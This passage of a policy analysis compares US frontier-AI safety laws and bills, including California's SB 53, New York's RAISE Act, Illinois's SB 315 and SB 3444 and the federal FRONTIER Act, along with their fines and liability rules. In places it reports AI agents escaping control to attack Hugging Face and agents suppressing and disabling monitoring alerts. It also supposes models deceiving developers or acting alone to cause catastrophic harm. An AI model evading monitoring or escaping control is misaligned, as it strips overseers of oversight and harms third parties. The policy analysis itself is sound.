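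Under SB 1047, if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million. The bill would not have given victims a new right to sue, but it would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers, as OpenAI's indemnity clause for business customers might otherwise have done.

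In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*, 2025). His point about size is partly right, but new dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, and a firm that spends $100 million on training can afford to test the result. SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's computing threshold.

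The companies had disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it and said Congress should make such rules, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, supported it.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote in response, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, and it sets no level of risk at which a developer has to stop. The legislature dropped the vetoed bill's audits, its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its penalties linked to training costs. It also dropped the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, since a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

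Supporters of SB 53 see this restraint as its strength. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experimentation and gives policymakers the information they need to write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the same reasoning as a response to a dilemma in which acting early can entrench bad policy and waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. The argument depends on SB 53 producing the information policymakers need.

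### The duties and the fines

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Every developer that has trained a model above the computing threshold must publish a report with each new model, describing its intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains what level of capability they consider dangerous, how they reduce the risk, how they protect the model from theft, and how they decide whether to use a model internally. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. If a company changed its statutory framework the way Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February, it would have to explain the change.

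SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation when they report a danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the state laws, lists similar protections in Illinois but not in New York.

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. The legislature first passed a tougher version, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep current information about their ownership on file with a state agency.

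| Law | Who it covers | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for a repeat |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | None | $1 million per violation |
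| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Same computing threshold, with extra duties for large developers | 72 hours | None | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same computing threshold, with extra duties for large developers | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The three enacted laws concern catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. None of them would have required OpenAI to assess how ChatGPT talks to a suicidal teenager. They do not apply to companies such as Character.AI that build on other people's models, and they do not cover pirated books or gas turbines. They are mainly relevant to two of the earlier cases, Anthropic's voluntary policy and the Hugging Face break-in.

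### What a $1 million fine means to a large developer

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and New York's $3 million in about 24. A company just above California's $500 million threshold takes in $1 million in about seventeen and a half hours.

Revenue gives a sense of scale, but deterrence depends on how much a company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would lose $20 million in profit if it delayed a new model by two weeks to finish the tests promised in its framework. Even if it were certain to pay a $1 million fine, it would gain $19 million by skipping the tests. The state would have to prove 20 separate violations to remove that gain. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly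 limit how many violations can accrue in a day, so a court might find that many, but a company cannot easily predict this. The $100 million penalty available under SB 1047 would have been enough to deter the developer if it saw at least a one in five chance of paying, but the penalty would have applied only if skipping the tests had led to harm or an imminent threat.

Developers face financial risks beyond the fine. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who can sue if false statements about safety mislead them and the share price later falls. California presumes negligence when a company's violation of a safety statute causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. This would help victims more if a developer had ignored its own framework than if it had filed a report late, because a late report seldom causes an injury. California's unfair-competition suit against OpenAI asks the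 court to make the company give up profits from allegedly risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That sum could far exceed $1 million. The European Union can fine developers a percentage of their worldwide turnover.

Nearly all of these threats depend on someone finding out that the company broke its promises. Whistleblower protection may therefore deter violations more than a higher fine would, especially in California and New York, which don't require anyone outside the company to check compliance.

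### SB 53's first year

Companies, including Anthropic, have published the documents that the law requires. The first public dispute over one came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied. Because companies can be punished under SB 53 for breaking their own frameworks, they benefit from writing them vaguely.

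The public knows much less about incident reports, because the law keeps them confidential. ObjectSecurity, a security company, says California must start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports the state received or whether any covered the Hugging Face break-in. The public learned of the 2026 incidents from the victims, the companies' posts and the press.

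SB 53 may not have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. The law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents injured nobody. Deception can also count, if a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk. In early October OpenAI published its finding that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reports. That looks closer to what the law covers than the break-in does.

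The 15-day deadline is also too long for incidents like these. OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July, five days before its agents began attacking Hugging Face. If SB 53 had covered that event, OpenAI could have waited until 20 July to report it, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, before the attack began. But an early report would have helped only if the state had acted on it, and no California agency had the power to halt the tests.

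Reporting deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. A company that monitors its models poorly can therefore take longer to report and still meet the deadline. A duty to monitor would close this gap better than a shorter deadline.

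California had announced no fine under SB 53 by late November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, says his department monitors the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). But the caption of his complaint against OpenAI lists the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, which are much older than SB 53. The unfair-competition claim could still rely partly on SB 53.

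This is a thin record for a law meant to generate evidence, though one year is a short time and officials may have learned more from the confidential reports than the public can see. Ziosi calls SB 53 a critical first step and says California needs to strengthen its testing of models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the state's emergency office and another has joined Anthropic. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) identified the same weakness before the law took effect, warning that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In 2026 California learned of the most serious incident in roughly that way.

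### The federal bills that would replace state law

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of pre-empting state AI laws then tried to do so through a defence bill, and 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to object (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself override a state statute.

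The leading proposal for one national rule is now the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced it in July, days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The bill takes most of its duties from the state laws and makes several stricter.

Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish model reports and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A loss of control would count even if it hurt nobody, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an auditor every year and publish a framework. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a federally licensed evaluator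 to assess their safeguards at least every six months. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or about 0.56% of $65 billion in revenue.

The licensed evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could pass this test even if its developer left out a safeguard worth far more than it cost. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits and $5 billion of harm, and that a $100 million safeguard would halve the harm. The model would pass without the safeguard, although a court applying negligence would probably ask why the developer had not bought it. A model could also pass even if the people at risk got none of the benefits. Evaluators could still recommend the safeguard, and federal regulations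 might demand more than the bill's definition does.

The bill would also protect evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A careless evaluator could lose its licence but would owe victims nothing. Without some protection, few organisations might take the job, since one disaster could bankrupt them. The FRONTIER Act would not give developers this immunity, but Illinois SB 3444, covered in the next section, would shield them directly.

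Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require testing, published safety plans, whistleblower protection, incident reports and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The draft builds on Anthropic's published framework, which would apply to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. Anthropic has an obvious conflict of interest in writing its own regulations. But it dropped its promise to pause because its rivals would not stop, and if that reason was sincere, it should want a rule that also binds them.

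The two proposals differ most over who could stop a dangerous model. California's latest recommendations, published in November, add a third version.

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | When | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Can review a final order, but generally not the provisional order of up to 45 days that precedes it |
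| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Must agree first |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control | Can suspend an order after it takes effect |

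A company that defied an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Anthropic's version protects developers better against a mistaken or political order, but a judge may need days to hear the evidence, and an escaped model can do damage in hours. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the laboratories have disclosed came near $1 billion in damage or caused widespread deaths. The power to halt a model under Anthropic's draft would therefore have been of little use in the Hugging Face case.

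### California's November 2026 recommendations

The state recommendations Newsom unveiled on 18 November propose that the state, rather than each company, set minimum safety standards, and that independent organisations test models throughout training, development and release (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents instead of 15 days, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

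In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. He now wants the state to be able to order a shutdown. He has a reasonable defence, since he asked for evidence and the events of 2026 provided it, but Hugging Face and the other victims were harmed before he had it. Nobody can know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. It would probably have required OpenAI to report earlier failures within 72 hours, and an auditor would already have been checking the company's controls.

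The recommendations also address a weakness in Illinois's law, which lets developers choose and pay their own auditors. Rif Saurous of the research nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The experts suggest that state officials could assign auditors instead. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this idea. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that when auditors of polluting factories were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked afterwards, they reported more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution. Pollution is much easier to measure than an AI model's danger, so the gain might be smaller for AI audits.

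The proposals are not binding because they need the legislature's approval (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### One national rule or many

State laws for frontier developers closely resemble one another, so complying with several of them has so far added little burden. This weakens the usual argument for a national rule, that fifty different laws would burden companies that sell the same model everywhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also follow. The case for a national rule will become stronger if California sets its own technical standards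 or limits on AI self-improvement.

A better argument is that a state may favour a local industry whose risks fall mostly on people elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. A catastrophe could kill people in any state or country, but only Californians vote for the legislature that regulates most of the companies. But California has passed the first of these laws and is suing one of its largest companies, so local interest has not prevented it from acting. The federal government also has reasons to favour the industry, as the Justice Department showed when it tried to end the lawsuit over xAI's turbines.

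Opponents of pre-emption argue that states legislate faster than Congress. Since the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, the states have enacted three laws and Congress has enacted none. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The speed of that change is also a reason not to let Congress alone revise the rules. ARI objects that adopting SB 53 as the national standard would extend the law's lack of verification to every state. The FRONTIER Act's audits meet much of this objection.

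The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause is narrower than the moratorium the Senate rejected. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting, which is most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do. They could still enforce general laws and rules that protect minors, so the families' lawsuits and California's case against OpenAI should be able to continue. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce the federal duties, but a federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

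Pre-emption under Obernolte's bill could begin before the federal duties do, so states might have to stop enforcing their disclosure rules up to a year before federal law required a framework from developers. The bill also would not restore the states' powers if a court struck down the federal duties, for example on First Amendment grounds. An earlier draft would have limited pre-emption to three years, but the bill as introduced sets no end date.

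The clause does not mention emergency shutdowns or limits on recursive self-improvement. If California enacts its recommendations and Congress then passes the FRONTIER Act, the state could lose its audit and reporting rules but keep its power to shut down a model. Developers would argue that the federal emergency procedure leaves no room for a state one, and a court would have to decide.

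## Liability shield or strict liability: the rival bills in the United States

The state safety laws for frontier developers do not settle who pays for a catastrophe, so victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law, which usually means proving negligence. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from lawsuits over the worst harms if they published their safety plans. The ARCH Act, a template for state legislatures, would instead make developers pay for such harms however careful they had been. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models.

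### Two bills with nearly the same threshold

SB 3444 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The ARCH Act is short for Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*.

| | Illinois SB 3444 | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million of computing | Those that have used more than 10^26 operations in training and control a model capable of catastrophic harm |
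| Harms covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting alone in a way that would be a crime for a human | At least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, over $1 billion in property damage within a year, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| What the developer must show | That it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, followed a published safety protocol, and published a report with the model | Its care is irrelevant, so it can only dispute that its model caused the harm |
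| Who may sue | Nobody, if the shield applies | Any victim, alone or in a class action, and the attorney general |

Both bills leave harms below about $1 billion to ordinary law, so liability changes abruptly at that threshold. Under SB 3444, a careless developer could owe the full amount for $900 million of damage and nothing for $1.1 billion. Once the damage was close to the threshold, the developer would have had less financial reason to stop it growing. Under the ARCH Act, a careful developer would usually owe nothing for $900 million of damage and the full amount for $1.1 billion. This cutoff is also arbitrary, but it gives the developer a reason to contain an accident.

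SB 3444 required little of developers in return for protection from liability. The safety protocol had to summarise how the company tested for danger, protected its models from theft and monitored them after release, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of this and required no outside check. Developers could redact trade secrets, and they could skip the paperwork for a new model if they did not reasonably foresee a material difference in risk from one they had already evaluated. Following another state's similar framework also counted as compliance, so a company that already published a safety framework under California's SB 53 would have gained the liability shield with almost no extra work.

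The ARCH Act does more than remove the need to prove fault. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full sum from any one of them, leaving that developer to recover the others' shares. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to business customers, or rely on arbitration clauses and liability caps like those in OpenAI's terms. Shavell wanted a developer's backers to have a reason to demand safeguards, but the act would not give them one because it exempts passive investors and lenders.

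The ARCH Act is also unclear about who can sue. It gives that right to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", but if $1 billion of damage is spread over a thousand businesses, no single business has suffered all of it. A court would probably read the phrase to include each victim, but a legislature could easily make this explicit.

### OpenAI's support and the bill's failure

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 in February 2026, and OpenAI testified for it that spring. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and for a federal framework. A company spokesperson said that approaches like this reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

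The argument about consistency has some support. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 3444 offered the same two routes to compliance. But consistent rules do not require a liability shield. The bill could have accepted the European code as proof of compliance and still let victims sue.

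Anthropic opposed the bill, which Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is an unusual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities and would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible". A poll by the Secure AI Project, a campaign group, found that 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though few people would support such an exemption for any industry in a poll.

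Cunningham himself wrote in April that sweeping relief for developers was "highly unlikely" to survive in the final bill, according to PPC Land (2026). In May, Niedermeyer told the state senate that OpenAI did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", in written testimony published in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said some people had mistaken the company's silence on that provision for support. That explanation is hard to accept, because the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

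The bill never reached a vote. It went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The legislature could revive it until its term ends in January 2027, but the bill has lost its main corporate supporter.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 instead, the audit and disclosure law described in the previous section. Governor JB Pritzker had signed it by early July (WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)). An earlier version, which Anthropic had supported from the start, would also have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The final law focuses on catastrophes, and only the attorney general can enforce it (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). Illinois therefore has neither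 a liability shield nor a new right for victims to sue.

### One accident under both bills

Suppose a criminal gang gets past a model's safeguards and uses it to take over the control systems of warehouses across Illinois. The resulting fires destroy $2 billion of buildings and goods but hurt nobody. The developer had trained the model with more computing power than the threshold in both bills, tested it carefully, and published and followed its safety protocol.

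The outcome under SB 3444 depends on how the gang used the model. If the gang directed each step, the damage would not be a "critical harm", because no weapon of mass destruction was involved and the model did not act alone. The shield would not apply, and the victims could sue for negligence, though they would probably lose against a careful developer. If the gang gave an AI agent a goal and left it to work for a week, the shield probably would apply. The bill would therefore protect a developer more when its model acted on its own than when a criminal directed it.

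The table shows what the developer would pay if the victims could trace the attack to the model and courts did not treat the gang's crime as breaking the chain of causation.

| Invented $2 billion attack | Ordinary negligence law | SB 3444 | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer, gang directs each step | Nothing | Nothing | $2 billion |
| Careful developer, agent works alone | Nothing | Nothing | $2 billion |
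| Careless developer, gang directs each step | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Careless developer, agent works alone | $2 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |
| Reckless developer, agent works alone | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

SB 3444 would mainly have spared a careful developer legal costs and the risk that a jury would wrongly find it careless. A developer that was careless but not reckless would have benefited much more. The careful developer in this example also has the most to lose under the ARCH Act, and it can fairly complain that it did everything a reasonable company would do.

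Having to pay for the damage would still affect what the developer did beforehand. Suppose the yearly chance of such an attack is 1%, and a further safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve it. The safeguard would prevent an average of $10 million of damage a year, so it would be worth its cost to society. A developer under the ARCH Act would buy it. Under negligence, the developer would buy it only if it expected a court to consider the safeguard part of reasonable care. A developer with SB 3444's shield would have no financial reason to buy it where the agent works alone. Even with the safeguard, $10 million of expected damage remains each year. The developer pays for this under the ARCH Act, while the warehouse owners and their insurers pay under the other two rules.

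The ARCH Act bars the defence that a model acted autonomously, but it does not mention criminals who misuse one, so the developer could also argue that the gang caused the fires. Alaska's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), after thieves had set off stored explosives. It held the companies responsible for the explosives strictly liable because such a crime was foreseeable. Courts in other states need not follow that decision, so a legislature that wants developers to pay for misuse should write that liability into the act.

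### The proposals in between

Most other bills would let some victims recover damages without proving that the developer was careless, but would require them to prove something about the model. The table lists the proposals roughly from most to least protective of developers.

| Proposal | When the developer would pay | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | For catastrophes, only if it was reckless or worse, or did not meet the publication conditions | Back in committee, May 2026 |
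| Rhode Island H 8052 | If the model behaved less carefully than a person doing the same job should | House Judiciary Committee, February 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | If the model was defective | Template for states |
| AI LEAD Act (Congress) | If the model was defective or unreasonably dangerous, whatever care the developer took | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
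| New York A8833 | If a large model causes certain injuries to people who were not using it | Assembly committee, January 2026 |
| Illinois HB 5044 | If a chatbot injures its user, whatever care the company took | House Rules Committee, March 2026 |
| ARCH Act | If the model causes a catastrophe | Template for states |

Rhode Island's bill treats a model somewhat like an employee. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), a developer could not argue that software is incapable of having a mental state. That argument is one of the obstacles to holding OpenAI vicariously liable for the Hugging Face break-in. A developer would escape liability if it showed that its model met the standard of care for humans doing the same work. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* (2026), the bill was referred to committee the day it was introduced.

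That defence covered only strict liability claims in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), but the 2026 version makes it an "absolute defense" that also defeats common law claims. Suppose an AI bookkeeper sends a client's money to a fraudster who would have fooled a competent human bookkeeper, and a $1,000 test would have shown the developer how to prevent it. The client could argue negligence under the 2025 version but not under the 2026 one. The bill is therefore partly a liability shield, although Weil, who advised on liability bills in Rhode Island and New York, is one of the strongest critics of SB 3444.

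The Rhode Island approach would probably not help the warehouse owners, because the gang intended the fires. Senator Victoria Gu, one of the bill's sponsors, said that it was for accidents in which a system does something harmful that the user never intended, according to What's Up Newp.

Alex Bores, who also sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced New York's bill (New York State Senate, *A8833*, 2025). It would impose strict liability for injuries that large models cause to non-users, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). This fits Weil's observation that non-users cannot switch to a competitor. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) would instead protect users, by treating chatbots as products and making a company liable for injuring a user even if it had taken all reasonable care in the design. Such a rule would help bereaved families like the Raines far more than the ARCH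 Act, which counts deaths only if there are at least 100.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a developer would be strictly liable for a defective or unreasonably dangerous system even if it had taken "all possible care", unless somebody else had substantially modified the system. A business that uses an AI system could be liable as if it were the developer if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The warehouse owners would still have to show that the model was defective, perhaps by pointing to a safeguard that would have stopped the gang at a reasonable cost. That is close to proving negligence, but the argument would be about the model, not what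 the developer's staff knew.

The Future of Life Institute has drafted its own compromise. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* classifies frontier models as products and lists what a court should consider when deciding whether one is defective, including how well its refusals withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them. It also treats a model's outputs as part of the product, so a judge would no longer have to separate a chatbot's design from the ideas it expresses, as Judge Conway did in the Character.AI case. A developer would surely challenge that provision under the First Amendment.

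The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would also shield developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals rely on AI to serve clients, provided the developer publishes documents describing the model. This shield is easier to defend than the one in SB 3444, because the professional can check the model's advice and remains liable for her own carelessness. Nobody plays that role when a criminal uses an AI agent against a warehouse.

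### Damages for a risk that nobody could pay for

The ARCH Act would not solve the judgment-proof problem, because no company could pay for a disaster that cost $10 trillion. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes combining strict liability with punitive damages. Courts would award these on top of compensation when a company's conduct caused a smaller harm that it could pay for, but that could have been an uninsurable catastrophe.

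Suppose a developer's conduct carries a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. The same conduct also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller harm that the company can pay for, say $50 million. If the company owes $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller harm happens, it expects to pay 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

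| Invented figures | Chance | Payment if it happens | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the smaller harm | 1% | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Total | | | $10.5 million |

If the developer owed only compensation, it would not buy a $5 million safeguard that removed both risks, because the safeguard would save it only $500,000. If it also owed punitive damages, the safeguard would save it $10.5 million. The company would pay after the smaller accident, while there is still someone to sue it.

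Punitive damages in most states require malice, recklessness or something similar, so legislatures or courts would have to change the rule before a developer that was merely unlucky could owe them. The Constitution is a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in the example is 20 times the compensation. If the punitive damages were limited to nine times the compensation, they would be $450 million, and the developer would expect to pay $5 million of the $10.5 million, less than half.

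Weil has some support in *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the compensation and took into account the much larger harm that the defendant's scheme might have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit, and most potential victims of a $10 trillion disaster would not be. A legislature could avoid the problem by having the state collect the money as a penalty, although courts can strike down excessive fines too. The ARCH Act caps most of its civil penalties at $5 million per violation, one two-hundredth of the amount needed in this example.

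The figures are also guesses. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the right award is $10 billion. Expert witnesses would disagree by far more than that, and a jury would have to choose. Weil can point out that any regulator who sets a safety standard makes the same estimate less openly, but a regulator can revise its standard later, which isn't possible with a judgment the company pays once.

A company may also be able to prevent the smaller harm without making a catastrophe less likely. If a $1 million filter stopped the $50 million accidents but left the one-in-a-million risk unchanged, the developer would buy the filter and owe nothing more. Punitive damages reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the two kinds of accident share a cause. The Hugging Face break-in is a plausible example, because poor containment of agents could also lead to a much worse escape. An engineered virus may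 cause a catastrophe without a smaller accident first.

### Benefits the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan defends negligence on the ground that AI brings benefits its maker cannot charge for. Suppose a careful developer can release a model that will earn it $300 million and bring $500 million of benefits to people who never pay the developer. Despite all reasonable care, the model is expected to do $400 million of harm. Releasing it would bring society an expected net gain of $400 million. Under strict liability the developer expects to lose $100 million, so it does not release the model. Under negligence it owes nothing, so it releases the model and earns $300 million.

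If outsiders gain only $50 million, the release leaves society $50 million worse off. A developer would still release the model under a negligence rule, but not under strict liability. Which rule is better depends on how large the benefits to outsiders are compared with the harm that remains after reasonable care, and nobody has measured either for frontier AI.

Weil's reply that developers would still build models if they had to pay for the damage is plausible for everyday harms. A company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue would not abandon its models over an expected $400 million of liability. His reply is less certain for models with little commercial value, such as those a developer gives away to researchers, and strict liability would probably discourage those releases most.

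Negligence is also a poor way to reward useful models. It spares careful developers the cost of the harm they leave with others, whether or not their models do outsiders any good. The developer of a model that finds new medicines gets the same relief as the developer of an equally dangerous model that writes advertising copy, and if two models are equally useful, the developer of the more dangerous one gets more. A government that wanted to reward medical research could fund it directly and still make developers pay for harm. Ramakrishnan could answer that governments seldom pay for such benefits in full, so in practice developers would face strict liability without the subsidy meant to balance it.

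Congress protected a useful industry in another way when it passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. Vaccines protect people who never buy them, and lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. The law shielded manufacturers from most claims and set up a fund to compensate injured people without proof of fault. The fund is paid for by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. SB 3444 would have copied only the shield, so the warehouse owners would have lost their claims and received nothing in exchange.

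### Whether liability stops companies from looking for risks

Ramakrishnan also warned that a company may avoid investigating its models because plaintiffs can use what it finds. LASST and California have both used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Whether companies now investigate less is unknown, and an outsider would find it hard to tell.

This problem is worse under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer has to pay regardless of what it knew, so its internal reports cannot make it liable, and finding a danger early helps it avoid an expensive accident. Ramakrishnan's warning therefore partly undermines his own preference for negligence. But it does count against Weil's proposal for punitive damages, because a company's private estimate that a model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster would be the plaintiff's best evidence for a $1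 billion award.

SB 3444 would have given companies an even stronger reason not to investigate their models' risks. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer that found a danger and released the model anyway could lose the liability shield, while one that had never investigated would probably keep it. The exemption for models that the developer did not expect to be riskier would have created the same incentive.

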